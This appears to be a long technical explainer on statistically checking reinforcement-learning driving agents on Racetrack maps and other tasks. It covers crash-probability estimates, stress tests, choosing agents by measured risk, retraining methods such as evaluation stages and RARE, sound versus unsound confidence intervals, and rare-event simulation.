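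The crash probability generally rose with the distance from the goal line. This would happen even if the driver had the same small risk of crashing at every step, because the risks add up over a longer trip. One exception was the left turn just before the goal on Barto-small, where the crash probability was relatively high although the remaining trip is short, so the network must have handled that turn badly.

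Klauck concedes that a crash probability of 0.1 is far above the error rates that critical software often has to meet, and explains that the aim was to demonstrate the method, not to train the best possible drivers. For comparison, a driver that picked its accelerations at random reached the goal in less than 1% of runs, except from cells right at the goal line. Another driver followed a handwritten rule that heads for the nearest goal cell and keeps its speed low enough to stop before any wall in its way. Over large parts of the tracks, it reached the goal only moderately less often than the best networks, but it was clearly worse near the start of Ring and in the first half of Barto-big.

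The rule does worse because it drives right along the walls when they block the direct way to the goal, and a single failed action can then cause a crash. The networks learned from experience with failing actions to keep some distance from the walls, even though the training reward did not depend on that distance. This supports training a driver in a model with realistic chances of failure.

### The same driver on a more slippery road

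In training, an acceleration failed with probability 20%. Gros and colleagues then tested the Barto-big driver on a road where it failed with probability 50%. A short calculation shows how much harder this is. Take the car from the earlier example, which heads straight for a wall with three free cells in between and brakes at every step:

| Speed towards the wall | Crash probability at 20% failure | Crash probability at 50% failure |
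|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 87.5% |

A driver that has learned to approach walls at speed 2 has about an 8% risk of crashing each time on the road it was trained on. On the new road, the same behavior makes it crash in nearly half of its runs. The network can't adapt because none of its 15 inputs indicates how slippery the road is.

No policy could avoid every failure on such a road. To find out how many failures are unavoidable, Gros and colleagues removed the network from the model and used mcsta, the exact model checker of the Modest Toolset, to calculate the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy could achieve from each cell.

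The network matched the optimal driver only near the goal line and did much worse elsewhere. Even the optimal driver wasn't certain to reach the goal, so an engineer might decide that testing with a 50% failure rate is too harsh. But the slippery road doesn't explain the whole shortfall, since the optimal driver did better on the same road.

The comparison is a little unfair because the optimal policy is calculated for a failure rate of 50%, whereas the network was trained only at 20%. The network's shortfall therefore combines mistakes it would also make at 20% with behavior that is right at 20% but wrong at 50%. One could separate the two by calculating the optimal policy for 20% and running it at 50%. If that policy also did badly, the shortfall would be due more to the choice of training conditions than to the learning.

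The published optimum is for the slippery road, where 50% of actions fail, but the best possible driver on the familiar road, where 20% fail, must do at least as well. A failed action leaves the velocity unchanged, and so does an acceleration of (0,0), so a driver on the familiar road can imitate the slippery one by sometimes choosing (0,0). If it chooses the intended acceleration with probability 0.625 and (0,0) otherwise, the intended acceleration takes effect with probability $0.625 \times 0.8 = 0.5$. Wherever the network does worse on the familiar road than the slippery-road optimum, the difference is therefore due entirely to the network's policy.

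The calculated optimum is approximate because mcsta uses value iteration. If the iteration stops too early, the optimum is too low, and the network looks closer to optimal than it is. Klauck considers large errors of this kind rare.

Surprisingly, the stress test showed that in a small area near the start line, the network reached the goal more often on the slippery road, between 25% and 50% of the time, compared with less than 25% before. Klauck explains that the network had learned to stop or drive in circles there. A car that circles has to brake and turn at the right moments, and when half of those actions fail, it drifts out of the area and into cells from which the network can steer it to the goal. An average over the whole map would have hidden this, and might have made the network look more robust than it is.

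### Computing time

Simulation requires evaluating the network at each step of each run, but Gros and colleagues called the extra time negligible. They measured 1 to 4 milliseconds per evaluation, plus at most 6 milliseconds to set up the network at the beginning. The handwritten rule, which needs no network, took more simulated runs to check because it drove more riskily, so its results varied more. Gros and colleagues warn against reading too much into a comparison with a single handwritten rule.

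To see how the computing effort grows with the size of the problem, they enlarged Barto-big by factors of up to five in each direction. The largest version was the model with almost 150 million states. They trained five networks for each size, since networks of the same overall quality can still perform very differently from place to place. Klauck adds that the failure rate in this study was set to only 10% to make the task easier on the very large maps.

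The time needed per starting cell grew linearly with the size of the map because the trips became longer. The number of runs hardly changed, and it varied more between the five networks than with map size. This is expected statistically, since the number of runs needed for a given precision depends on how mixed the outcomes are. Similarly, a pollster needs no larger sample for a large country than for a small one.

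The result should carry over to other models with very many states, as long as single runs stay short. It is weaker evidence about larger networks, because all the drivers in the study had the same small network. A network that processes camera images can have millions of weights, and the time per evaluation would then no longer be negligible.

The computation needed to check every starting cell on a map rises steeply as the map is enlarged, because the number of cells grows with the square of the enlargement factor and each cell also takes longer to check. The study took 158,377 processing hours, or about 18 years on a single machine. Klauck, writing a few months earlier, gives 114,129 hours. The work is easy to divide among many machines because no cell depends on any other. The study covered one car on an otherwise empty track. With a second car, a full map would need a test for every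 pair of positions.

### Why half-trained drivers take longest to check

Gros and colleagues also checked networks at various stages of training, from 5,000 to 45,000 practice runs. The checking time first rose with training and then fell. A network early in its training crashes quickly almost every time, and a well-trained one nearly always reaches the goal, so a few hundred runs can be enough to estimate the crash probability of either. A half-trained network crashes in some runs and reaches the goal in others, so the estimate takes many more runs.

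If $p$ is the probability of reaching the goal, the number of runs needed for a fixed margin of error is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$. This product is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0475 at $p = 0.95$, so the half-trained driver needs about five times as many runs.

The same pattern appeared within a single map. Gros and colleagues compared a good and a bad driver on Barto-big at three times its original size. Near the start line, where the bad driver hardly ever reached the goal, it was much quicker to check than the good one. In the first bend, where the bad driver only sometimes got through, checking it could take ten times as long as checking the good driver, or longer.

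A quick check is therefore not evidence that a driver is good. Good drivers are easy to check only because the permitted error of 0.01 is so wide, and a stricter test would take far more runs.

### Cars that are already moving

Every estimate on these maps is for a car that starts at rest. This is not a limitation for the game itself, because a race begins with a stationary car on the start line. The simulated runs include plenty of fast driving, but only in the combinations of position and speed that this driver reaches on its own. They don't show how it would drive if it took over a moving car, or if a knock sent the car in an unexpected direction. The training runs also began at rest, so the network may have had little or no training in such states.

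Klauck reports tests of this kind made for TraceVis, a program that displays simulated runs in three dimensions. The researchers started the car on each cell with up to 25 velocities, from −2 to 2 in each direction, leaving out those that led straight into a wall. They also recorded which wall cell the car hit. Barto-small had 5,473 combinations of position and velocity, and testing them and recording every run took 17 hours on 25 virtual machines.

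These tests exposed mistakes that the earlier maps had not shown. From one position just before the last bend on Barto-small, the driver had a high chance of reaching the goal overall. With two of the starting velocities, however, it tended to cut the corner and hit the wall, although neither velocity pointed directly at a wall. In another case, the car started in a narrow passage, moving left and away from the goal. The safest response would have been to stop and then drive towards the goal. Instead, the driver accelerated hard to the right, into a curve that would just miss the opposite wall if every action succeeded. This was risky because each action had a 20% chance of failing.

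The same tests also revealed an error in the model, because some cars that started out heading directly for a wall did not crash. The researchers traced this to a wrong initial value in the vehicle automaton, introduced when they adapted the model for TraceVis. The maps for stationary cars could not have revealed the error, since a car at rest isn't heading for anything. More simulated runs would not have helped either, because each would have followed the same faulty rule.

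The tests included no starting speeds above 2 in either direction, and a driver has the least time to correct a mistake at these speeds.

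## Choosing and retraining agents by their measured risk

Engineers can also measure an agent's risk during training and use that measurement to decide which version of the agent to keep and what it should practise next. Usually they rely on the return instead, keeping a network from a high point on the training curve, which plots the average return over recent practice runs.

### What the average return leaves out

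Gros and colleagues checked the driver for Barto-big, the larger Barto map, after 70,000 and 90,000 practice runs. Between those points, the average return rose slightly to its highest value. The overall probability of reaching the goal also rose, but in an area near the start of the track it fell below 0.25. Someone choosing a network by average return would have kept the later one, even though it was much worse in that area.

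An average can hide such a loss. Suppose 5% of the cells lie near the start and the goal probability there drops from 0.6 to 0.2. This lowers the average over the whole map by 0.02. If the goal probability rises by 0.03 in all the other cells, the average still goes up.

Discounting makes the loss even harder to see in the return. With a reward of 100 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.99, a successful 5-step trip has a return of about 96, and a successful 40-step trip about 68. A failure far from the goal therefore lowers the average less than a failure close to it. A driver that often crashes in a difficult area can also raise its return by stopping there instead. Klauck found that the Barto-big network stopped or drove in circles near the start line, possibly for this reason.

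On the Ring map, a car can reach the goal by two routes. Gros and colleagues trained one agent only from the start line and another from random cells all over the track. The agent trained from the start line happened to find the goal by the bottom route first, so it kept practising that route and never learned to drive the top part of the track. Its training curve didn't show this gap because its practice runs didn't go there.

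Whether this is a fault depends on how people will use the driver. One route is enough for a car that always starts at the line and stays on course, but a car that may start elsewhere needs both routes. Comparing the two drivers' training curves would not show which is better, because random starting cells are closer to the goal on average. Discounting then reduces the reward less, so the return is higher even for equally good driving.

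### Choosing among saved networks

MoGym, the toolbox that trains and checks agents on the same JANI model, makes it easy to check an agent repeatedly during training. In 2022 its developers trained a Racetrack driver for about 22 minutes on a laptop, saved the network after every 1,000 practice runs and estimated each one's probability of reaching the goal. Late in training, the average return was fairly steady, but some of the saved networks were near-optimal while others reached the goal in only about 20% of runs.

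The best network reached the goal with an estimated probability of 97.30%, compared with 99.99% for an optimal driver. The network therefore failed in 2.7% of runs and the optimal driver in about 0.01%. Even if the estimate for the network was a full percentage point too low, the network failed more than a hundred times as often as the optimal driver.

In another MoGym task, a car has to cross a city with traffic lights and reach its destination without an accident. The best network had an estimated goal probability of 86.57%, slightly above the calculated optimum of 86.45%. No policy can beat the optimum, but the network's figure comes from simulated runs, and the difference of 0.12 percentage points is well within the permitted error of one percentage point.

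Picking the network with the best estimate from many makes it likely that the estimate exceeds the optimum. If ten networks are all optimal and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that none of the ten estimates exceeds the optimum is only about one in a thousand.

Training failed on two other tasks, which came from a collection of models for testing verification tools. In one, lifts must carry coins to a given floor and can fall to a lower one. In the other, devices on a FireWire connection must elect a leader. The agents reached the goal during training, but the networks did not generalise from these successes. MoGym's developers suspect the large number of actions, most of which exist only to synchronise the automata in the model. A model that suits a model checker may therefore need a new set of actions before an agent can learn from it.

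The MoGym experiment compared the return with the goal probability. In their 2025 work on PyDSMC, the tool for checking agents in ordinary simulation programs, Gros and colleagues found that a training curve can show even the return inaccurately. They trained agents on Racetrack and on MinigridSafe, a set of grid tasks for research on safe learning. After every learning step, they also simulated separate runs only to measure the agent's current return.

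Most of the time, the training curve and the evaluation curve lay outside each other's 95% confidence intervals. They also peaked at different times, and the agent at the training curve's peak was substantially worse than the best agent from the same training. The curves differ partly because agents explore during training by taking some actions at random, which they would not do in use. The training curve also averages over a limited number of runs, and the network keeps changing during those runs.

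Averaging the training curves of ten agents that differed only in their random numbers did not solve the problem. Gros and colleagues add that such an average is of limited use because an engineer would deploy the best of the ten.

They concede that checking after every learning step takes a lot of computing and may be impractical. They also looked for cases in which the training curve is good enough, and found a few. In some, the two curves nearly coincided; in others, the agent at the peak of the training curve was about as good as the best one. They call these cases rare but give no count, so it is unclear how often an engineer could rely on the curve. Recognising such a case also requires doing the evaluation runs.

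### Evaluation stages: more practice where the agent is weak

If a check finds a weak area, an obvious response is to train the agent more there. Training could instead maximise the goal probability from the start. Meerkamp (2020) tried this in *Deep Statistical Model Refinement*, using a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0 for everything else and no discount, so that the expected return equals the goal probability. On Barto-small, with half of all actions failing, the agent learned to drive reasonably well, but within a few thousand further practice runs it forgot everything and never recovered.

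Meerkamp explains that without a discount, being close to the goal is worth hardly more than being far away. Neighbouring cells have almost the same value, so small errors in the network's estimates determine which action it selects. In one test with no action failures, the car made 30 moves but visited only five positions because it kept driving left and right.

Gros, Groß and colleagues (2023) therefore keep the usual rewards in *DSMC Evaluation Stages* and use the measured goal probability only to decide what the agent practises. Their algorithm works as follows:

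1. Divide the possible starting states into regions. In Racetrack, each free cell with the car at rest is a region of its own.
2. Train the agent in the normal way for 10,000 practice runs.
3. Take one representative state from each region $J$ and estimate by DSMC how well the current agent does from there. The result is a score $E(J)$ between 0 and 1, which can be the goal probability or a rescaled return.
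4. Shift training towards the regions with low scores, train for another 10,000 practice runs and go back to step 3.

On Racetrack they repeated steps 3 and 4 ten times, for a total of 110,000 practice runs. They tested two ways of shifting the training. One changes where practice runs begin. If $\beta(J_i)$ is the original probability of starting in region $J_i$, the new probability is

$$p(J_i) = \frac{(1 - E(J_i) + \epsilon)\,\beta(J_i)}{\sum_j (1 - E(J_j) + \epsilon)\,\beta(J_j)}.$$

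The constant $\epsilon$, which they set to 0.2, keeps the agent practising in regions it has already mastered, so that it doesn't forget them. Suppose there are two regions, equally likely at first, with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Their weights are $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$ and $0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9$, so three quarters of the practice runs begin in the weaker region. Without the constant, seven eighths would.

The other way changes which experiences the agent learns from without changing the starting points. Deep Q-learning, the training method behind the Racetrack drivers, stores past steps in a memory called a replay buffer and learns from random samples of them. The modified version samples a step more often if the run it came from began in a low-scoring region.

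### Gains and costs

Gros and colleagues tested the method on Barto-big and on two new maps, River and Maze, which have dead ends where the car must first drive away from the goal. When they used the return as the score, the agent performed more evenly across the map. In the best of several trainings, the variance of the return from cell to cell was up to about 40% lower than with ordinary deep Q-learning. In an earlier round of experiments, where they averaged over the trainings instead, it was up to about 50% lower.

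They then used the goal probability as the score. They also applied the method to dueling deep Q-learning, a variant with a different network structure, and to an actor-critic method, which trains the policy directly instead of choosing actions by their estimated returns. The table below includes MiniGrid, a grid task with six randomly moving obstacles.

| Training method | Task | Goal probability with evaluation stages |
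|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | River and Maze | Higher, mostly with larger gains in dead ends |
| Deep Q-learning | Barto-big | No gain |
| Deep Q-learning | MiniGrid | Higher, especially in difficult areas |
| Dueling deep Q-learning | Maze | Similar overall, higher in dead ends |
| Dueling deep Q-learning | MiniGrid | Higher with changed replay, slightly lower with changed starts |
| Actor-critic | Barto-big | Higher, but still worse than deep Q-learning |
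| Actor-critic | River | About the same |

Gros and colleagues designed two of the three maps, River and Maze, to bring out local weaknesses, so these maps favour the method. On Barto-big, which they didn't design, the method didn't improve deep Q-learning's goal probability. They attribute this to the map's simpler structure.

Meerkamp's thesis, which tested an early form of the method, found a similar result on Barto-small. The average goal probability rose only from 92.67% to 92.83%, although the optimum was 95.41%. Most starting cells on that map are about equally difficult, and every trip from the left part of the map passes through the same stretch, so an ordinary agent already practices the hard places often. Evaluation stages seem to help mainly when a task has difficult spots that few practice runs would otherwise reach.

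The checks can also take longer than the training. Meerkamp simulated 738 runs from every free cell after each 1,000 practice runs. For the 233 cells of Barto-small, 50 checks took 25 minutes in total, compared with 17 minutes for the training. On Maze, which has 606 cells and longer trips, each check took about 230 seconds, while the 1,000 practice runs between checks took only about 40 seconds. Meerkamp still advises against longer gaps between checks, because the agent's performance from a single cell could change considerably within 1,000 practice runs.

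*DSMC Evaluation Stages* has ten times as many practice runs between checks. By Meerkamp's timings, checking agents on Maze would then take a little over half as long as training them. Gros and colleagues gave every method the same number of practice runs, but they didn't give the ordinary methods extra computing time to match the time spent on checks. Part of the advantage might therefore disappear if the ordinary agents trained for longer, though their flat training curves suggest that this wouldn't help them much.

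### RARE: restarting from states the agent has visited

Evaluation stages need starting states spread over the whole task. In many tasks, every run begins in the same place, so checking the starting states would cover only that place. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with RARE, a method that builds an archive of states the agent has visited and starts further practice runs from them.

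RARE adds two kinds of states to the archive: states unlike those the agent has seen often, and states where the network's estimate of the return is inconsistent with its estimate for the next state. Before each check, RARE reduces the archive to a fixed size, for example by keeping states that are as far apart as possible. It then estimates the agent's performance from every remaining state and from the original starting states. RARE shifts more of the training to the archive as the agent performs better from the original starting states.

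RARE also gives more practice to states with a high regret, which is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's current one. Evaluation stages instead favour states with a low score, even if no agent could do much better there. Suppose the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.25 from an icy bend, where the best possible probability is 0.30, and with probability 0.60 from an easy straight, where the best possible is 0.95. Evaluation stages would give more practice to the bend, although the agent can gain at most 0.05 there, while RARE would favour the straight, where it can gain up to 0.35.

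However, the optimum is unknown, so RARE uses the best score from earlier checks of similar states instead, or 1 if there are none. This can make the estimated regret too low in parts of the task where the agent has never been good. If the agent scored 0.1 there at the first check and still scores 0.1 at the next, the estimated regret is zero, although a good driver might reach 0.9.

On a Racetrack map where the car always started in one of two cells, the agent trained with RARE reached the goal with probability 0.74. Ordinary deep Q-learning achieved 0.50. Go-Explore, an exploration method that also restarts from saved states but doesn't check the agent's performance, achieved 0.65, so restarts alone account for much of the improvement. Scherer (2025) noted that researchers had so far shown RARE to work only in discrete settings, which leaves out most physical control tasks, where positions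 and speeds vary continuously.

### Does training on the results spoil the next check?

An agent that trains on a model checker's findings might pass the next check without becoming safer, just as students who have seen the exam questions can get a high mark without knowing the subject.

Scores from checks during training tend to overstate the performance of the agent that an engineer picks. Meerkamp kept the network with the highest average goal probability in any check and conceded that this favours the luckiest network over the best. Suppose that ten networks all reach the goal from a given cell with probability 0.90. If the engineer estimates each probability from 738 runs, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.917 on average. The bias is much smaller for an average over hundreds of cells, but it matters for claims about a single dangerous cell.

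The engineer can fix this problem by stopping training, picking a network and checking it again with new random runs, which a simulator can supply indefinitely. As long as the network no longer changes, the new estimate has its full stated confidence, however the engineer trained and selected the network. The checks during training can then be quick and rough, because the safety claim doesn't depend on them.

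New runs can't correct an error in the model, and an agent may learn to exploit one. Under the original collision rule of Racetrack, for example, an agent could have learned to jump over walls as a shortcut. Evaluation stages could make the problem worse, because the method moves training away from regions that look safe, even when they look safe only because of an error.

The final check can also miss weaknesses in states that no check covered. In Racetrack, Gros and colleagues measured the gains on the same starting states that had served as representatives, all with the car at rest. The MiniGrid results are better evidence that the gains extend beyond the representatives, because each region there includes every possible placement of the obstacles and the final check used random placements.

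For a more independent test, an engineer can leave some conditions out of training, such as certain starting speeds or a more slippery road, and use them only in the final check. If the retrained agent also does better than the original under those conditions, it has probably become a better driver in general.

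## How many simulated runs a safety claim needs

A few hundred simulated runs can show that an agent crashes in fewer than 1% of its attempts. Showing that it crashes less than once in a million attempts takes millions of runs. A careless choice of statistical method can make either claim wrong. PyDSMC, the Python tool Gros and colleagues used to compare training curves with actual performance, illustrates these problems well. It checks trained agents in any environment that follows Gymnasium, the most common programming interface for reinforcement learning tasks. Such an environment needs only two functions: "reset", which starts a new run, and "step", which carries out an action and returns the next observation, the reward and whether the run has ended.

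### Error, confidence and coverage

PyDSMC reports an average over many runs and an interval around it. The user chooses the permitted error $\varepsilon$, which is half the width of the interval, and $\kappa$, the permitted probability that the interval misses the true value. Setting $\kappa = 0.05$ gives 95% confidence. A comment on the tool's download page, where Gros and colleagues explain the settings, wrongly describes $\kappa$ as the probability that the true value lies inside the interval. A user who followed the comment and set $\kappa$ to 0.95 would get intervals with only 5% confidence.

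The error can be absolute or relative. For a crash probability of 0.05, an absolute error of 0.01 allows estimates from 0.04 to 0.06, while a relative error of 0.01 allows only 0.0495 to 0.0505.

Coverage is the share of confidence intervals that would contain the true value if someone repeated the whole check endlessly. A sound 95% confidence method has at least 95% coverage for every possible true value. Many textbook methods reach 95% only on average over all possible crash probabilities. Their coverage tends to be worst for probabilities close to 0, the ones that matter in a safety check.

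### Sound and unsound intervals

The textbook choice is the normal interval. If a share $\hat p$ of $k$ runs ends in a crash, the 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{k}}.$$

The normal confidence interval treats the error of the estimate as if it followed a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when crashes are few. Budde and colleagues tried it on a model whose average depends on a one-in-a-thousand outcome. With 500 runs, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 39% of the time. The outcome never occurs in $0.999^{500}$, or 61%, of such experiments, and the interval then shrinks to the single wrong value 0.

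The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this by calculating the probability of each possible crash count directly. Its upper limit is the highest crash probability that would still give at least a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of crashes or fewer. Its lower limit is the lowest crash probability that would still give at least a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number or more. The method works for any number of runs, but only for yes-or-no outcomes such as "crashed".

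Hoeffding's inequality also covers quantities such as the return, provided they have a known minimum and maximum. It allows for the largest possible spread of values between these bounds. EBStop, which suits relative errors, instead estimates the spread from the runs and checks after each run whether it can stop. It still needs the bounds, because the runs so far may not have included a few extreme values.

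| Method | What it can estimate | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, Student's t | Any average | No |
| Clopper-Pearson | Probabilities | Yes |
| Hoeffding | Bounded quantities, absolute error | Yes |
| EBStop | Bounded quantities, relative error | Yes |
| DKW | Bounded quantities, fixed number of runs | Yes |

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality puts a band around the whole distribution of results. Gros and colleagues applied it to an agent that averaged 25.81 points over 10,000 runs of the game Breakout, and got an interval of 24.84 to 37.54 for the average. The interval extends much further above the average than below it because the band is 1.36 percentage points wide on either side, so the method must allow for 1.36% of runs reaching the maximum score of 864, which would add almost 12 points to the average.

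Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* that the same band also gives sound intervals for other quantities, such as the average return over the worst 30% of runs. They added these quantities to modes, the simulator used for the Racetrack results. Such quantities are useful in a safety check because an average over all runs can hide a few disastrous ones. But with 10,000 runs the band is too wide to reveal much about the worst 1%.

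PyDSMC uses statistically unsound methods by default. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are flawed but include them because they are customary and need fewer runs. The difference is small for a crash probability, where the sound Clopper-Pearson method needed only about twice as many runs in their experiments. It is larger for returns. In Minigrid, the grid task with three moving obstacles, the sound method EBStop needed 249,000 runs to estimate the discounted return to within 2.5%, while an interval based on the normal distribution would have needed roughly 14,000.

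Specialised verification tools have had the same weakness. Budde and colleagues looked at ten tools that can keep simulating until their estimate of a probability is within a given error, and found that only two used a sound method by default.

### Runs needed for a given error

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs in advance. For a quantity between $a$ and $b$,

$$k \geq \frac{(b-a)^2\,\ln(2/\kappa)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

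A probability lies between 0 and 1, so $b-a = 1$. With an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula gives $3.689/0.0002$, which rounds up to 18,445 runs. Clopper-Pearson needs at most 9,701 for the same guarantee. That maximum applies when half of all runs end in a crash, and PyDSMC uses this worst case to fix the number of runs before it starts.

| Permitted error | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson, worst case |
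|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 2,952 | about 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 9,701 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | about 961,000 |

By Hoeffding's formula, cutting the margin of error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs, while raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only 44% more.

For an error of one in a million, the formula gives 1.8 trillion runs. Checking a good agent takes fewer, because the formula's number is large enough even for an agent that crashes half the time.

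### Runs needed to rule out rare crashes

When crashes are very rare, it is better to ask how long a record without any crash has to be. An agent with crash probability $p$ completes $k$ independent runs without a crash with probability $(1-p)^k$. To show with 95% confidence that the crash probability is below some limit $p_0$, an engineer needs enough runs that an agent at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

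$$(1-p_0)^k \leq 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k \approx \frac{3}{p_0}.$$

The Minigrid check managed about 249,000 runs in 45 minutes on a 24-core machine. At that speed, the times would be as follows:

| Crash probability to rule out | Runs without a crash | Time at Minigrid's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about half a minute |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 9 hours |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | just over a year |

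Minigrid is a tiny task. A realistic driving simulator would take far longer per run.

An agent also has to be much safer than the claim requires to have a good chance of passing. If its true crash probability is one in two million, it has only a 22% chance of completing three million runs without a crash. At one in ten million, the chance is 74%.

If a crash occurs, the engineer cannot simply add runs until the results pass. A plan that allows one crash needs about 4.7 million runs instead of three million, and the engineer has to choose it before the runs begin. Otherwise an unsafe agent gets several chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing is more than 5%.

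The same problem affects tools that recalculate the interval during the test and stop once it is narrow enough. The normal interval is narrowest after a lucky stretch with few crashes, so this rule tends to stop the test when the agent looks safer than it is. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) identifies this error in most earlier work on a related problem, finding the best policy in an MDP with unknown probabilities. The paper instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, all contain the true value, so a tester can check the result after every run and stop at any time. Its program needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best, though this saving may not carry over to checking a fixed agent.

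### Zero collisions and eighteen failures

The published PyDSMC results include a failure probability of zero. In Minigrid, the agent's collision probability is 0.0 with a normal interval of [0, 0], and the table lists 1,000 runs as enough for the estimate to converge. Taken literally, the interval rules out any collision, ever. Clopper-Pearson would have given an upper limit of

$$1 - 0.025^{1/1000} \approx 0.37\%.$$

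An agent that collides once in a thousand runs on average has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a collision. If it does, the normal-approximation confidence interval for its collision rate is [0, 0].

A collision probability of 0.37% is well within the error of 0.025 that Gros and colleagues requested. The simulation also continued past the first 1,000 runs because the return took 249,000 runs to converge. The widths of the other Minigrid intervals match this larger number. If none of these runs had a collision, the Clopper-Pearson limit falls to about 0.0015%, or one in 67,000. That would be a respectable result for a small grid task, but the table shows only an interval of [0, 0] and 1,000 runs.

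By contrast, the Half Cheetah result seems to rest on too few runs for the precision the article states. In this task, a simulated two-legged robot has to run as fast as possible. Gros and colleagues measured how often a run ends with a negative return, which they treat as a sign of poor control. Their estimate is 0.009, with an interval from 0.0049 to 0.0131. The article states a relative error of 2.5% for everything except the goal probability, but the interval's half-width of 0.0041 is nearly half the estimate. The numbers fit 18 failures in 2,000 runs, whereas a relative error of 2.5% would have taken about 677,000 runs. The program must therefore have applied the 0.025 as an absolute error.

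An absolute error of 0.025 is too large to be useful for a failure probability of 0.009, because it allows anything from 0 to 0.034. A relative error suits rare failures better, but EBStop would never stop for an agent that never fails, since no error is a small enough fraction of zero. For a safety claim, it is usually more practical to fix the number of runs and report the upper Clopper-Pearson limit. With 18 failures in 2,000 runs, that limit is 1.42%, slightly above the normal interval's upper limit of 1.31%.

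As on the Racetrack maps, the 95% confidence applies to each interval separately, so on average one or two of the 33 intervals in the PyDSMC table would miss the true value even if every method were sound. D'Argenio and colleagues correct for this by dividing the permitted error probability among the intervals. If a safety claim rests on five quantities, computing a 99% confidence interval for each gives at least 95% confidence that all five intervals contain the true values.

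### An average above the stated maximum

Gros and colleagues report an average undiscounted return of 208.79 in ProcGrid Traffic Gym (PGTG), the driving task with traffic. This looks impossible, because they state that the undiscounted return lies between −100 and 150. Even the discounted average, 170.49, is above the stated maximum.

The stated maximum is wrong. According to the article, the agent earns 100 in total for the intermediate goals and 150 for the goal line, so a perfect run earns 250. The average is consistent with this maximum. The agent reached the goal in 84% of runs, which contributes $0.84 \times 250 = 210$ to the average. The other 16% of runs earn between −100 and 100 each, so they can shift the average by at most 16 in either direction.

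Whether the slip matters depends on which bounds the program used. Gros and colleagues used EBStop for this return, and EBStop's guarantee holds only if the bounds are correct. The possible returns range from −100 to 250, a span of 350 points. If the program used a span of 250, the interval was not sound, regardless of its label in the table. The article doesn't specify which bounds the program used.

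The estimate is probably fine. With 23,000 runs and a standard deviation of 97, a normal interval would be about ±1.3, while the published one is ±5.2. Anyone can settle the point in about two minutes with the trained agents and evaluation program that Gros and colleagues published. The crash probability of 8% is unaffected either way, since a probability always lies between 0 and 1.

### Importance splitting and importance sampling

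Ordinary simulation spends nearly all its time on runs in which nothing goes wrong, while rare-event simulation concentrates on runs that come close to a failure. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) describes the two main approaches to rare-event simulation, importance splitting and importance sampling.

Importance splitting divides the way to the failure into levels, so that getting from one level to the next is not rare. Take a Racetrack car that heads for a wall at speed 1, with nine free cells in between, and brakes at every step with a 20% chance of failure. It crashes only if the brakes fail ten times in a row, which has probability $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million. The level can be the number of brake failures so far:

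1. Start 1,000 runs and simulate one braking attempt in each. The brakes fail in about 200 of them. Save the state of the simulation in those runs.
2. Start 1,000 new runs from the saved states and simulate the next braking attempt. The brakes fail again in about 200.
3. Repeat this up to level 10, then multiply the ten shares together.

If each share is close to 0.2, the product is close to the true probability. The whole procedure takes 10,000 very short runs and gives an estimate with a standard error of about 20%. Ordinary simulation would need about 240 million runs for the same precision.

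The method depends on a good importance function, which assigns each state a number for how close it is to failure. In the braking example, the choice is obvious. For larger models, Dengler and colleagues describe how to generate the function automatically by searching backwards from the failure states and counting the fewest transitions from each state to a failure. The number of levels also matters. Most runs end before reaching the next level if there are too few, and the simulator wastes time copying runs if there are too many.

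Counting transitions can be a misleading way to judge how close a system is to failure. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) deals with systems whose failures depend on rare combinations of timing. In one system it revisits, the quickest way to a failure requires a backup power supply to break down twice, each time almost as early as possible, while the mains supply lasts as long as possible. Knowing which parts are currently working isn't enough to tell how close the system is to this failure, so Dengler and colleagues included the remaining times in the importance function.

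A neural driver could cause similar trouble if it steers safely along a wall for a long time and then misjudges a bend it enters from the middle of the road. An importance function based on distance to the wall would multiply the harmless runs along the wall. The estimate would still be right on average, but it could vary so much that the method saves little or nothing.

Importance sampling makes the failure more likely and then corrects for the change. If the simulated brakes fail with probability 0.8 instead of 0.2, the car crashes in about 11% of runs. Each crash then gets a weight of $(0.2/0.8)^{10}$, just under one in a million, which brings the average back to one in ten million. According to *Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026), splitting, unlike importance sampling, leaves the simulator's probabilities unchanged, but it needs a measure of progress towards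 the rare event.

### Checking an agent without a formal model

PyDSMC needs no formal model, so it can check agents on most of the tasks that machine learning researchers use. But the step and reset functions provide much less information than the JANI files that modes uses, which limits rare-event simulation. A backwards search for an importance function needs a list of transitions, and importance sampling needs access to the probabilities. Splitting with a handmade importance function is still possible if the simulator can save its state and resume from it. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) specifies that each saved checkpoint must include everything the simulator needs to restart. The agent's observation is usually not enough. In Minigrid, for instance, it shows only part of the grid. Some Gymnasium environments can save their full state, but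 the interface doesn't require it.

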